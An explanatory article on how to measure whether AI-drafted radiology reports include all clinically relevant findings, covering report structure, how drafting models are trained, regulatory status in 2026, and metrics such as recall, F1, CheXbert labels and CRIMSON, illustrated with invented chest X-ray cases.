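# Testing whether AI-generated radiology reports cover all clinically relevant findings

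## How radiology reports are written and how AI drafts them

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specializes in reading medical images) records what an X-ray, CT scan or other image shows and what it means for the patient. The doctor who ordered the scan often acts on the report alone. AI systems can now draft the report from the image, and a radiologist then reviews, edits and signs it. The main reason for using them is a shortage of radiologists. In the United States, the use of non-invasive imaging among Medicare enrollees grew by 85% between 2003 and 2016, while the number of practicing radiologists grew by 13%, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026).

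An AI-drafted report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a finding that should have changed the patient's treatment. Comprehensiveness, or coverage, is the share of necessary findings that a report includes. A finding is one observation about the image, either abnormal (fluid around a lung) or normal (a heart of ordinary size). Measuring coverage requires deciding which findings a report should include, and that depends on how radiologists write reports.

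### The parts of a report

Most reports have four parts. Here they are in an invented report on a chest X-ray.

| Part | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The clinical reason for the scan, as given by the doctor who ordered it | Three days of fever and cough; sharp chest pain since this morning |
| Comparison | Earlier images that the radiologist looked at alongside this one | Chest X-ray from last year |
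| Findings | Observations about the image, usually region by region | Hazy opacity in the right lower lung. Small right pleural effusion. New 8 mm nodule in the left upper lung. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax. |
| Impression | The radiologist's conclusions, often with advice | Right-sided pneumonia with a small effusion. New nodule; recommend CT. |

An opacity is an area that looks whiter than it should, a pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a nodule is a small round spot that is occasionally an early cancer. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around the lung, which can be an emergency.

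Three of the five findings are abnormal and one is normal. The fifth, "no pneumothorax", is a pertinent negative, which is an explicit statement that a finding relevant to the clinical question is absent. A pneumothorax can cause sharp chest pain, so the ordering doctor wants to know that the radiologist looked for one. If the report didn't mention it, the doctor would have to guess whether the radiologist had found no pneumothorax or had not checked.

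Whether a negative finding is pertinent depends on the indication. If a patient has a swollen ankle and no chest symptoms, the report can omit "no pneumothorax." Comparison with earlier images also matters, because a nodule that has not changed in years is usually harmless, while a new one may need a CT scan. Some radiologists list every normal structure and others just write "otherwise normal," so two competent reports on the same film can contain quite different numbers of statements.

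### From image to text

Software that drafts a report directly from an image is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. One component, the image encoder, turns the image into numbers. Tran and colleagues explain that in the most common current designs, the encoder cuts the image into small patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and adjusts each list based on all the others. The numbers for a patch at the base of the lung therefore also reflect the rest of the chest. For a CT scan, a three-dimensional stack of images, developers can use small cubes instead of flat patches.

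The other component is a text decoder, a language model similar to those behind chatbots. It writes the report one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image and the text so far. The software picks a likely one, appends it, and repeats until the report is finished.

Developers set those probabilities by training the model on past examples, each pairing an image with the report a radiologist wrote about it. Most of the 14 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of roughly 300,000 such pairs from one Boston hospital. For each word in the radiologist's report, training adjusts the model's internal settings to make that word slightly more probable in that position for that image.

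Newer commercial models add stages to this training process. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Harrison.ai trained its research model in three stages. The developers first adapted a general language model to the vocabulary of radiology reports. They then used about six million image-report examples to train the image encoder to distinguish the right description of an image from wrong ones, which gradually became more similar to the right one. Finally, they trained the combined system on question-and-answer conversations built from real cases. The model handles mammograms and X-rays of the whole body, which is unusual because the field has concentrated heavily on chest X-rays. Most of the evidence about coverage of findings also comes from chest X-rays.

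A model trained on past reports is trained to reproduce what radiologists wrote, which includes only some of what the images showed. If a radiologist saw an old rib fracture and thought it not worth mentioning, that example rewards the model for leaving it out too.

A model can leave out a finding even more often than the radiologists whose reports it was trained on. Suppose 100 training images show mild wear in the spine and radiologists mentioned it in 30 of the reports. A well-trained model with no other information would give the mention a probability of about 0.3, and software that always picks the more probable continuation would then leave the wear out of all 100 drafts. If radiologists had mentioned it in 70 reports, the software would include it in all 100. Real models also use the rest of the image and often the indication, so the results will rarely be this uniform. But there is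 no reason to expect a model to be more thorough than the reports it learned from unless its developers take steps to make it so.

Some evidence suggests that models inherit habits from their training data. Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, finds that they have "very different personalities", largely because their training data come from different places, such as outpatient centers, emergency rooms and intensive care units (Palmer, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, 2026). This is one expert's impression, given to a journalist, but it is what one would expect from how the models are trained.

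Rare findings are a separate problem. A model that has seen very few examples of a condition may not recognize it, even if radiologists always reported it. Mall and colleagues oversampled under-represented conditions in the conversation stage so that common findings would not crowd out rare but important ones. This is a sensible way to address rarity, but it does much less for findings that radiologists often saw and seldom wrote down, because those findings are missing from most of the reports.

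### Omissions and false findings

An omission is a finding that should be in the report but is missing. A false finding is one that the report contains but the image does not support; AI researchers usually call it a hallucination. Leaving the nodule out of a draft of the invented report above would be an omission, and including a rib fracture that the patient does not have would be a false finding. A draft can also deny a finding that is present, for example by stating "no pneumothorax" when the image shows one. The finding is still missing, but the draft also contains a sentence that a reviewer can check and find wrong.

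Developers can choose how certain the model must be before the software includes a finding. Requiring near certainty will produce few false findings but many omissions, and a looser rule will do the reverse. Commercial pressure favors the strict rule. Developers have mostly validated older radiology AI on whether it detects a single condition with high sensitivity, meaning that it misses few cases. A drafting system can produce any of thousands of findings, and Sham Sokka of the imaging company DeepHealth told Palmer that such systems must therefore also be highly specific, meaning that they seldom report a finding that is absent. Radiologists have already abandoned many detection tools that produced too many alerts to double-check. Mall and colleagues apply methods that reduce hallucination while the model is writing. Only a test of coverage could show whether such methods also suppress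 true but uncertain findings.

Omissions are arguably more dangerous than false findings in a draft. If the draft reports a left-sided effusion that does not exist, the radiologist reads the sentence, checks the left side, sees no fluid and deletes the sentence. If the draft leaves out a nodule in the left upper lung, no sentence prompts the radiologist to look there. To catch the omission, the radiologist has to search the whole image as if there were no draft, and that search is a large part of the work the draft was supposed to save.

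The argument assumes that reviewers let the draft guide their search. A radiologist who reads the image before opening the draft should catch a nodule missing from the draft about as often as before. But the companies' own descriptions suggest that many radiologists will not work that way. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting startup Cognita, told Palmer that the radiologist's job changes from dictating a full report to checking and editing statements. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, adds to the problem. Aidoc (2026), another company that makes drafting software, lists it among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

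Two considerations weaken the argument about omissions. Automation bias also applies to false findings, since a reader who has just read "faint opacity" may well persuade themselves that they see one. Radiologists working alone also miss findings, some of which a draft will contain. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a press release, the company reports that its drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 types of finding. That figure comes from the company's internal validation and doesn't show how many findings the drafts missed that the radiologist would have caught alone. The argument about omissions is a good reason to test for them, but measuring how often radiologists fail to catch them requires studies of radiologists working from drafts.

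### Where drafting products stand in late 2026

In the United States, a company needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software that drafts a report from an image. The usual route for radiology software is 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of devices with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

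Three makers of drafting software have announced a Breakthrough Device Designation, which falls well short of any of these. Cognita's came first, in March 2026, as Hall reported in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Aidoc announced one for its chest X-ray product, First Read, on June 25, and Harrison.ai had announced one by the end of November. The FDA generally cannot disclose a designation before it authorizes the device, so the companies' statements are the best confirmation available. Aidoc and Harrison.ai both state that their drafting products are for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared or approved them.

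A Breakthrough Device designation gives a company more contact with FDA staff during development and priority review of its submissions. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, a company can request one at any time before it applies to market the device, which must still meet the agency's standards for safety and effectiveness. By June 30, 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations, and 210 of those devices (about 16%) had received marketing authorization.

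Aidoc's designation covers four life-threatening findings, but the company expects First Read to report on more than 100 prespecified findings. It declined to give Healthcare Dive the full list because the product is not yet on the market. Outside evaluators therefore cannot yet tell whether a finding missing from a report would be a model failure or simply not on the list.

The FDA had not cleared any product of this kind as of late June 2026, according to Palmer, although some radiology practices were already using the tools in research studies that ethics boards had approved. The FDA had probably still cleared none by December, but this is less certain because its published list of authorized Breakthrough devices runs only to June 30 and leaves out devices that never had a Breakthrough designation.

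Some products already on the market are easy to confuse with these. In September, DeepHealth received clearance for software that detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, which is a different job from writing the report (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). HOPPR sells a tool that does draft reports, by placing findings from other AI models that a practice has chosen into each radiologist's usual template (Imaging Technology News, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). The abnormal findings in such a draft are therefore limited to those the chosen models can detect.

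South Korea has moved faster. Its regulator approved Soombit.ai's AIRead-CXR on or before April 8, according to The Biotech Review's *Beyond the Headline*, which describes this as the country's first approval of a generative AI medical device. In June, the regulator approved M4CXR, Deepnoid's chest X-ray drafting product, as Kim reported in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (2026).

### Recall, precision, F1 and Kendall's tau

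Four measures recur in research on generated reports. The invented report from earlier has five findings: opacity, effusion, nodule, normal heart size and no pneumothorax. An AI draft might contain four findings: the opacity, the effusion, the normal heart size and a rib fracture that does not exist.

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of the true findings that the draft contains. Here the draft has three of the five, so recall is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the natural measure of coverage, but it depends on which findings the evaluator counts. If the evaluator had not counted "no pneumothorax" as a finding that belongs in the report, recall for the same draft would have been 3/4 = 0.75.

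Precision is the share of the draft's findings that are true. Three of the four are, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75. Precision is needed alongside recall because a draft that listed every known abnormality would have excellent recall for abnormal findings but would be useless.

F1 combines the two into a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

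F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which sits closer to the lower of the two, so a draft cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. F1 has a serious drawback for measuring omissions, however, because it treats precision and recall symmetrically. A draft with precision of 0.60 and recall of 0.75 has the same F1, 0.67, as a draft with precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.60, although the first misses far fewer findings. An F1 score reported without recall therefore does not show how complete a draft is.

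Kendall's tau measures something else: how well two rankings agree. Researchers use it to check whether an automatic score puts reports in the same order as radiologists do. Suppose radiologists rank four drafts, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D, and an automatic score ranks them B, A, D, C. Four drafts make six pairs. The two rankings agree on four of the pairs and disagree on two (A against B, and C against D). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

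tau = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

A tau of 1 means identical order, −1 means exactly reversed order, and a value near 0 means no consistent relation. When radiologists count errors instead of ranking drafts, a good score should have a strongly negative tau, because more errors should go with a lower score. Error counts also produce many ties, so researchers often use tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for them. Tau depends only on order, so a score that ranks a draft missing a comma above one missing a lung cancer gets full credit for that pair, however small the gap between the two scores.

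## Deciding what a complete report must contain

The choice of which findings a report ought to contain can by itself move the coverage of a single draft from 0.50 to 0.83.

### The formula

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) define coverage for text of any kind in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*. They break a text into atomic statements, claims too small to split further, and calculate the share of relevant statements that an answer covers. Because they consider it practically impossible to list every fact an answer should contain, they assume that a fixed set of source documents holds everything important and have a language model filter out whatever is irrelevant to the question.

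For radiology reports the formula also needs weights, because missing a collapsed lung is worse than missing an old rib fracture:

coverage = Σ w(f) × c(f) / Σ w(f)

Both sums run over the required findings f. The weight w(f) expresses how much f matters, and c(f) is 1 if the report covers f and 0 if it does not. Evaluators who allow partial credit can use values of c(f) between 0 and 1. If every weight is 1 and there is no partial credit, coverage is the same as recall.

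The formula is undefined when no findings are required, because it divides zero by zero. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score a drafted chest X-ray report against a radiologist's, and assigns a score of 1 when neither report describes anything abnormal.

### An example case

In an invented case, a 68-year-old has a chest X-ray after a doctor inserts a central line, a thin tube that runs through a large vein to a point near the heart. The needle can puncture the lung during insertion, so the indication reads "line position, pneumothorax?"

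| What the image shows | Radiologist's report | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small right pneumothorax | Stated | Silent |
| Moderate left pleural effusion | Stated | Stated |
| 8 mm lung nodule | Silent | Silent |
| Well-placed central line | Stated | Stated |
| Aortic calcification typical for the patient's age | Stated | Stated |
| Normal heart | Stated | Stated |
| No consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia) | Stated | Stated |

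Every sentence in the AI-generated draft is true, but the draft leaves out a nodule and a pneumothorax. The radiologist also missed the nodule, and the ordering doctor had specifically asked about pneumothorax.

The draft contains five true statements, so a score that only counted true statements would not detect the missing findings. Dejl and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which divides the number of correct facts by a preset number K and caps the result at 1. With K set to 5, this draft would get a perfect score. The evaluator therefore needs a list of the particular findings the report must contain.

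### Visible, relevant or written

That list could include everything visible in the image, everything relevant to this patient and indication, or everything a radiologist wrote. Here is the draft's coverage under each option, with all weights set to 1. The line and the calcification count as abnormalities because neither is part of a normal chest.

| Required findings | Draft covers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
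| Abnormalities visible in the image | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Abnormalities relevant to this patient (all except the calcification) | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Abnormalities in the radiologist's report | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| All statements in the radiologist's report | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |

Requiring a report to include everything visible has the advantage that the list does not depend on what one radiologist noticed or thought worth mentioning. Radiologists leave out a good deal. In *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist compared 40 randomly selected chest X-rays with their reports. Most of the unreported findings were routine, such as worn spines, calcified aortas and monitor leads, but they occasionally included small nodules and subtle effusions. The patients had been in intensive care and these were their last X-rays before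 discharge, so radiologists had probably described some of the findings days earlier.

The same researchers also trained a model to predict death within 30 days of discharge. Adding the X-ray image to the patient's discharge notes raised the AUROC (a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.816 to 0.843. Adding the written X-ray report instead lowered it to 0.804. The notes already summarized X-ray results, so the report partly repeated them, which weakens the evidence that reports leave out relevant content.

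Taken literally, a requirement to report "everything visible" would include monitor leads. There is also no authoritative list of what is visible, so an evaluator has to compile a list from a panel of radiologists, a later CT scan or another AI model, and each of these sources has its own errors.

A radiologist's report takes much less work to use. Hospital archives already pair images with reports, and each report records a professional's judgment of what mattered in that patient. But a report always scores 1 against itself, even when it is incomplete, and the one in the example covers only four of the five visible abnormalities. CRIMSON would even penalize a draft that mentioned the missing nodule, because Baharoon and colleagues define a false finding as an abnormality in the draft that is absent from the radiologist's report.

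Professional standards come closest to requiring that reports include the relevant findings. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, states that a report should answer any specific clinical question or explain what prevents an answer. It lists pneumothorax and a significantly misplaced line among the findings that may call for urgent contact with the treating doctor. The College presents the document as an educational tool, not a legal standard of care. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists asks for "relevant and pertinent findings" and warns against irrelevant ones in its *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025).

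Relevance has drawbacks as a standard too, because competent radiologists will judge it differently. Relevance also depends on the indication, which the Royal College of Radiologists warns may be deficient, absent or misleading. If the ordering doctor had forgotten to mention the new line, an evaluator working from the indication alone might not have treated the pneumothorax as the central question.

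A safety test should still aim for relevance, because it is the only one of the three bases that depends on what could harm the patient. The other two are best treated as evidence of relevance. An evaluator might list the findings a panel can see in the image, then remove those that would not matter to this patient. The evaluator should set the rules for removal before anyone reads a draft. Otherwise, findings may be removed because the drafts omit them.

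An AI draft should be complete even though a radiologist will review it, because the radiologist edits it into the final report and may not add what it lacks. The American College of Radiology expects less of a preliminary report, but that report serves a different purpose. It can guide immediate treatment before the final report is ready.

### Normal findings

Doctors who order scans often want reports to include normal findings, partly because many of them take an omission as a sign that nobody looked. In a 2011 survey reviewed in *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018), half of the referring clinicians thought the radiologist might not have looked at a feature the report did not mention, and slightly over half of the radiologists expected them to think so. In a 2009 survey reviewed in the same paper, only 31% of hospital consultants accepted "normal examination" as a sufficient report. More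 recently, 78% of the clinicians who answered the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital* in South Africa wanted the report to address every organ system, normal or not.

How much detail referring doctors want depends on the patient. A 1995 survey that Brady describes asked 100 referring doctors to choose among styles of report. For a normal chest X-ray in a patient without chest symptoms, the most popular report was the single word "normal." If the patient had symptoms, they preferred descriptive detail.

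Professional bodies are less keen on including normal findings. In *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, Farmer, Bourne and colleagues (2020) compared six guidelines from around the world and found that only three recommended reporting them. One of the three was an earlier guideline from the Royal College of Radiologists, which now cautions that listing irrelevant negative findings can weaken a report's impact and lead to unnecessary tests.

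Normal findings also make coverage easy to inflate. Suppose a program ignored the image in the example and always printed the same text: heart normal, no consolidation, no effusion, no pneumothorax. It would cover two of the six statements in the radiologist's report while denying two abnormalities that are really there. Baharoon and colleagues avoid this by leaving normal findings out of CRIMSON altogether, on the grounds that radiologists differ too much in how they report them. (Jeong, Li and colleagues test how far such differences affect scores in *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026).)

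Leaving them all out goes too far for a safety test. If the patient in the example had no pneumothorax, "no pneumothorax" would be half the answer to the doctor's question, and CRIMSON would give a draft no credit for including it.

A workable rule is to require an explicit statement of each negative finding that answers the indication. The report can summarize or omit other normal findings. To judge summaries, evaluators can use Dejl and colleagues' test, under which a text covers a fact if any of its statements entails that fact, so "the lungs are clear" would cover "no consolidation." Evaluators should score the required negatives separately from the abnormalities, so that stock phrases cannot make up for a missed nodule.

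A one-word summary can also overstate what the radiologist checked. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, describe a model that drafts reports on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Before training it, they had a language model rewrite the radiologists' reports region by region, deleting every negative statement and entering "normal" for any region with no abnormality left. The instructions called for "normal" even where the original report had not mentioned the region, so a report that omitted the adrenal glands would be rewritten to say they were normal. The Royal College of Radiologists says that AI-generated formats should not imply scrutiny that did not take place, and this practice comes close to doing so.

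The format does help reviewers when Astra misses the only abnormality in a region, because the draft then contains a statement that the region is normal, which a radiologist can check. In one of the published examples, the draft listed the pelvis as normal although the prostate contained calcification.

### Wrong side or wrong size

Suppose the draft had reported the right-sided pneumothorax as left-sided. A score based only on the word "pneumothorax" would count the finding as covered. A strict evaluator would record two errors, an omission on the right and a false finding on the left.

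In CRIMSON, Baharoon and colleagues count a misdescribed finding as present but reduce its credit for each error that could change the patient's treatment, such as naming the wrong lung or writing "large" for "small." Writing "tiny" for "small" loses no credit, nor does giving a slightly different position within the same lobe. A measurement loses credit if it is off by more than 2 mm for nodules under 6 mm, or by more than 4 mm for larger nodules. A draft that gave the 8 mm nodule as 5 mm would therefore keep full credit, although a difference of that size can change the advice on follow-up.

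Partial credit for a finding on the wrong side is reasonable in drafts, since "left pneumothorax" at least prompts the radiologist to look for one. But CRIMSON is lenient with urgent findings, which keep two-thirds of their credit after one serious error, while findings in the next tier down keep half. If nobody catches the mistake, a doctor could put a chest drain into the wrong side. In a report that reaches the ordering doctor unchecked, a finding on the wrong side should count as missing.

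### Incidental findings

The nodule is unrelated to the line, so it is an incidental finding, one that turns up on a scan done for another reason, but it still belongs on the list. The findings that the American College of Radiology says may need special communication include significant, unexpected ones that may worsen and harm the patient if nobody acts on them. A nodule that might be an early cancer fits that description.

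Baharoon and colleagues would class aortic calcification in a 75-year-old as expected and give it no weight, but the same finding in a 25-year-old might need action. A consensus template for cancer imaging, *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, lets radiologists decide whether to report clearly benign incidental findings and recommends only a few words if they do.

The natural way to score such findings is to exclude them from both the numerator and the denominator, so that mentioning or omitting them doesn't change a draft's score. Kim and colleagues give a reason for caution, since some commonly omitted findings, such as emphysema and widespread wear in the skeleton, help predict a patient's survival. That is a good argument for giving prediction models the image itself, but a weaker one for putting every sign of age into a report meant to answer a question about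 a central line.

### What templates contribute

Many radiologists already use templates that list the required findings, with a field for each. Both colleges allow templates, and the British one adds that radiologists may drop fields that do not apply to the case.

Templates tend to make reports more complete. *Impact of a Structured MRI Reporting Template*, an audit of MRI reports on rectal cancer, found average completeness of 58.6% in free text and 91.3% with a template. Without a template, radiologists sometimes left out important negative findings. The audit had only 30 reports in each group and no significance test. *The influence of structured reporting*, a study of head and neck ultrasound, found completeness of 20.5% in free text and 72.4% with a template. *Structured reporting of x-rays for atraumatic shoulder pain* also found template-based reports more complete, which is relevant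 here because most research on AI drafts concerns plain X-rays.

These gains may partly reflect the scoring, since a template that prompts for the same items the evaluators score is almost certain to do well. A fully completed template also doesn't guarantee that the radiologist looked carefully. The systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology* includes a study in which templates pre-filled with standard text had no effect on error rates. *Radiology report*, a survey of referring physicians, cites some earlier research which found that structured reports can even be less accurate and thorough than free text. For AI drafts, a template is probably a good source for the list of required findings, but completed fields are probably poor evidence that a radiologist or a model examined the image properly.

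### Grading completeness without a list

Wang and colleagues asked two senior radiologists to grade CT reports for completeness on a ten-point scale, instead of writing a list of required findings. The radiologists did not know how each report had been produced.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Includes all lesions and clinically relevant findings |
| 7–8 | Includes all major lesions; lacks at most two minor ones, with no effect on diagnosis or decisions |
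| 5–6 | Includes all major lesions; lacks more than two minor lesions or negative findings, which makes it less thorough without fundamentally changing the interpretation |
| 3–4 | Lacks important lesions, which may affect diagnosis or treatment |
| 1–2 | Misses key abnormalities and offers only general negatives or vague description; may lead to serious diagnostic error |

A strength of the scale is that one important omission caps the grade at 4, however many other findings the report contains. The example draft has coverage of 0.83 against the radiologist's report, but it would get a 3 or 4 because it omits the pneumothorax.

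The scale's weakness is that the grade depends on which lesions count as major, which the criteria do not define. The radiologist's report in the example would get 7 or 8 if the nodule is minor and 3 or 4 if it is major. The scale also penalizes omissions that would not count under other rules. In one published example, an abdominal report written without AI received a 6 because it lacked an enlarged prostate, arteriosclerosis and degenerative changes in the lower spine. Baharoon and colleagues, writing about chest X-rays, use degenerative spine changes as an example of a finding that should carry no weight.

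Radiologists who worked with Astra wrote abdominal reports that scored about 11% higher for completeness. Wang and colleagues link the improvement to subtle findings that readers often miss, such as small kidney cysts, bone lesions and hardening of the aorta. Some of these findings matter to patients, but others are optional under the other standards, so the same reports might show a smaller gain if scored only on relevant findings.

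### Why coverage needs a limit on false findings

Coverage is a safety property because an omission can harm a patient even when everything in the report is true. Dejl and colleagues argue that omissions in sensitive fields can do as much damage as factual errors. In the example, the ordering doctor asked about a pneumothorax, but the report does not mention one. A cautious doctor would call the radiologist, but another might conclude that there is no pneumothorax and leave the patient untreated.

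Coverage is not enough on its own, however, because a draft that listed 40 abnormalities, including the five in the image, would have a coverage of 1 but a precision of only 0.125. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Wang and colleagues compared the disease categories in Astra's drafts with those in radiologists' reports. On abdominal scans from one outside hospital, recall was 0.76 and precision was 0.37, so almost two-thirds of the abnormalities in the drafts were absent from the radiologists' reports. Some of those may have been real findings that the radiologists left out. On chest scans from an outside hospital, recall was 0.44 and precision was 0.57. F1 was 0.49 in both cases, which hides the difference.

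CRIMSON subtracts false findings from the credit for correct ones. A blank normal template scores 0 when the radiologist's report contains abnormalities that carry weight. A draft that scores below 0 would probably take a radiologist more effort to correct than starting from the template. The score is a sensible measure of whether a draft is useful, but a poor measure of omissions. With equal weights, a draft that covers four findings and invents one gets the same score as a draft that covers three and invents none, although the second has missed a finding.

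It is better to set a limit on false findings per report and compare coverage only among systems that stay within it, so that developers cannot raise coverage just by loosening the certainty rule.

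## Scoring coverage with a fixed list of findings

Measuring coverage across thousands of reports takes the least work when the evaluator uses the same list of findings for every patient. Software labels the radiologist's report and the AI draft for each finding on the list, and the evaluator counts how often the labels match. This label-based score is fast to compute and repeatable, but an omission can lower it only if the missing finding is on the list.

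### The 14 labels

For chest X-rays, the usual list comes from *CheXpert*, a collection of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released for training image classifiers. They chose 14 observations that were common in the hospital's reports and clinically relevant. Twelve are abnormalities, and the other two are "Support Devices", which covers lines, tubes and other hardware, and "No Finding", which marks a report without any abnormality.

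Irvin and colleagues also wrote a labeler, a program that turns the text of a report into labels. It works in three steps:

1. It searches the impression for phrases that radiologists compiled, covering the various ways of referring to each observation.
2. It classifies each mention as negative, uncertain or positive. Some rules for uncertainty run before the rules for negation, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
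3. It combines the mentions into one label per observation. A single positive mention makes the label positive. Failing that, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. If there is no mention at all, the label stays blank.

These rules mislabeled some ordinary phrases. For example, the program labeled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive for fracture. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with a small language model. They trained it first on the old labeler's output and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled. On 687 reports from another hospital, its average F1 was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules. A radiologist scored 0.805 when measured against a second radiologist's labels.

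CheXbert is old for a language model, but researchers still use it. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (November 2026) reports CheXbert F1 on all 14 labels and on a subset of five.

### Scoring the example draft

Here are the labels for the invented central-line case, in which the draft omitted a pneumothorax that the radiologist had reported.

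| Label | Radiologist's report | AI draft | In the five-label subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Blank | Blank | |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened center of the chest) | Blank | Blank | |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| Lung opacity | Blank | Blank | |
| Lung lesion (nodule or mass) | Blank | Blank | |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | Blank | Blank | Yes |
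| Consolidation | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| Pneumonia | Blank | Blank | |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | Blank | Blank | Yes |
| Pneumothorax | **Positive** | **Blank** | |
| Pleural effusion | Positive | Positive | Yes |
| Pleural other | Blank | Blank | |
| Fracture | Blank | Blank | |
| Support devices | Positive | Positive | |

The usual score looks only at positive labels. A true positive (TP) is a label that is positive in both reports, a false negative (FN) is positive only in the radiologist's report, and a false positive (FP) is positive only in the draft. The draft has two true positives, one false negative and no false positives:

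recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4/5 = 0.80

On the five-label subset, the only positive label in the radiologist's report is the effusion, which the draft includes, so recall and F1 are both 1.0. The missed pneumothorax does not affect these scores because it is not one of the five labels, even though the ordering doctor had asked about it.

Irvin and colleagues chose the five findings for comparing their image classifier with radiologists, based on clinical significance and prevalence. Prevalence can't explain why they left out pneumothorax. It was positive in 9.2% of their training studies, while consolidation, which they included, was positive in 6.8%. A subset chosen to evaluate a classifier is a poor basis for a safety test.

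Other researchers use other subsets. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) has a three-label version (cardiomegaly, atelectasis and pleural effusion), on which the draft would again get 1.0. *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages over five conditions, including pneumothorax, and the draft's recall on those would be 1/2. A "CheXbert F1" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the labels it covers.

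*ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a public leaderboard that uses the 14 labels differently. Its SembScore treats each report's labels as a vector and calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If positive labels count as 1 and all others as 0, the example draft scores 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. Swapping the two reports would not change the score, so it cannot distinguish a draft that misses a pneumothorax from one that wrongly reports one.

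### Micro and macro averages

Micro-averaging and macro-averaging are two common ways to combine results across the reports in a test set. Micro-averaging pools the counts for all labels before calculating recall or F1. Macro-averaging calculates the measure for each label and then takes the mean.

Suppose a test set has 400 reports with an effusion and 20 with a pneumothorax, and the drafts include 360 of the effusions but only 5 of the pneumothoraces.

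| | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 360/400 | 0.90 |
| Pneumothorax | 5/20 | 0.25 |
| Micro-average | 365/420 | 0.87 |
| Macro-average | (0.90 + 0.25)/2 | 0.58 |

These drafts have a high micro-average because effusions are common. The macro-average shows a problem, but it is unstable when a label has few cases. With only two pneumothoraces in the test set, one draft could change that label's recall by 0.5. Neither average gives extra weight to dangerous findings.

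Papers often give both averages for both sets of labels, as in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025). Those four numbers are less useful for judging safety than recall on each urgent finding, given with the number of cases. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition in classifying chest X-rays, similarly includes the false-negative rate (one minus recall) for critical findings.

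Labeler errors also affect the results. In Smit and colleagues' test, CheXbert's F1 was 0.928 for pneumothorax but 0.664 for lung lesion, the label that would apply to the nodule in the example. If a draft mentioned a nodule in wording that CheXbert failed to recognize, the score would wrongly count the nodule as omitted.

### Findings and details the labels leave out

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much falls outside the 14 labels. They recorded 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries thinking aloud as they interpreted chest X-rays, and extracted 59 kinds of finding from the transcripts. Of about 126,000 mentions, 4,334 (3.4%) fit none of the 14 labels. Excluding mentions of "No Finding", the share is 4.9%.

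The true share in written reports is probably higher. The extraction found only 3,562 mentions of support devices in more than 100,000 readings, although Irvin and colleagues' labeler found such devices in 56% of the studies in their training set. The extraction therefore seems to have concentrated on main diagnoses, and minor findings are the most likely to fall outside a short list. Any finding beyond the 59 kinds would also be missing from the count.

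Even a small share of unlisted findings can matter a great deal, because some are urgent. The unlisted findings included 80 mentions of pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen, which can mean the bowel has ruptured) and 82 of pneumomediastinum (air around the heart and windpipe). A draft could omit all of these without losing credit.

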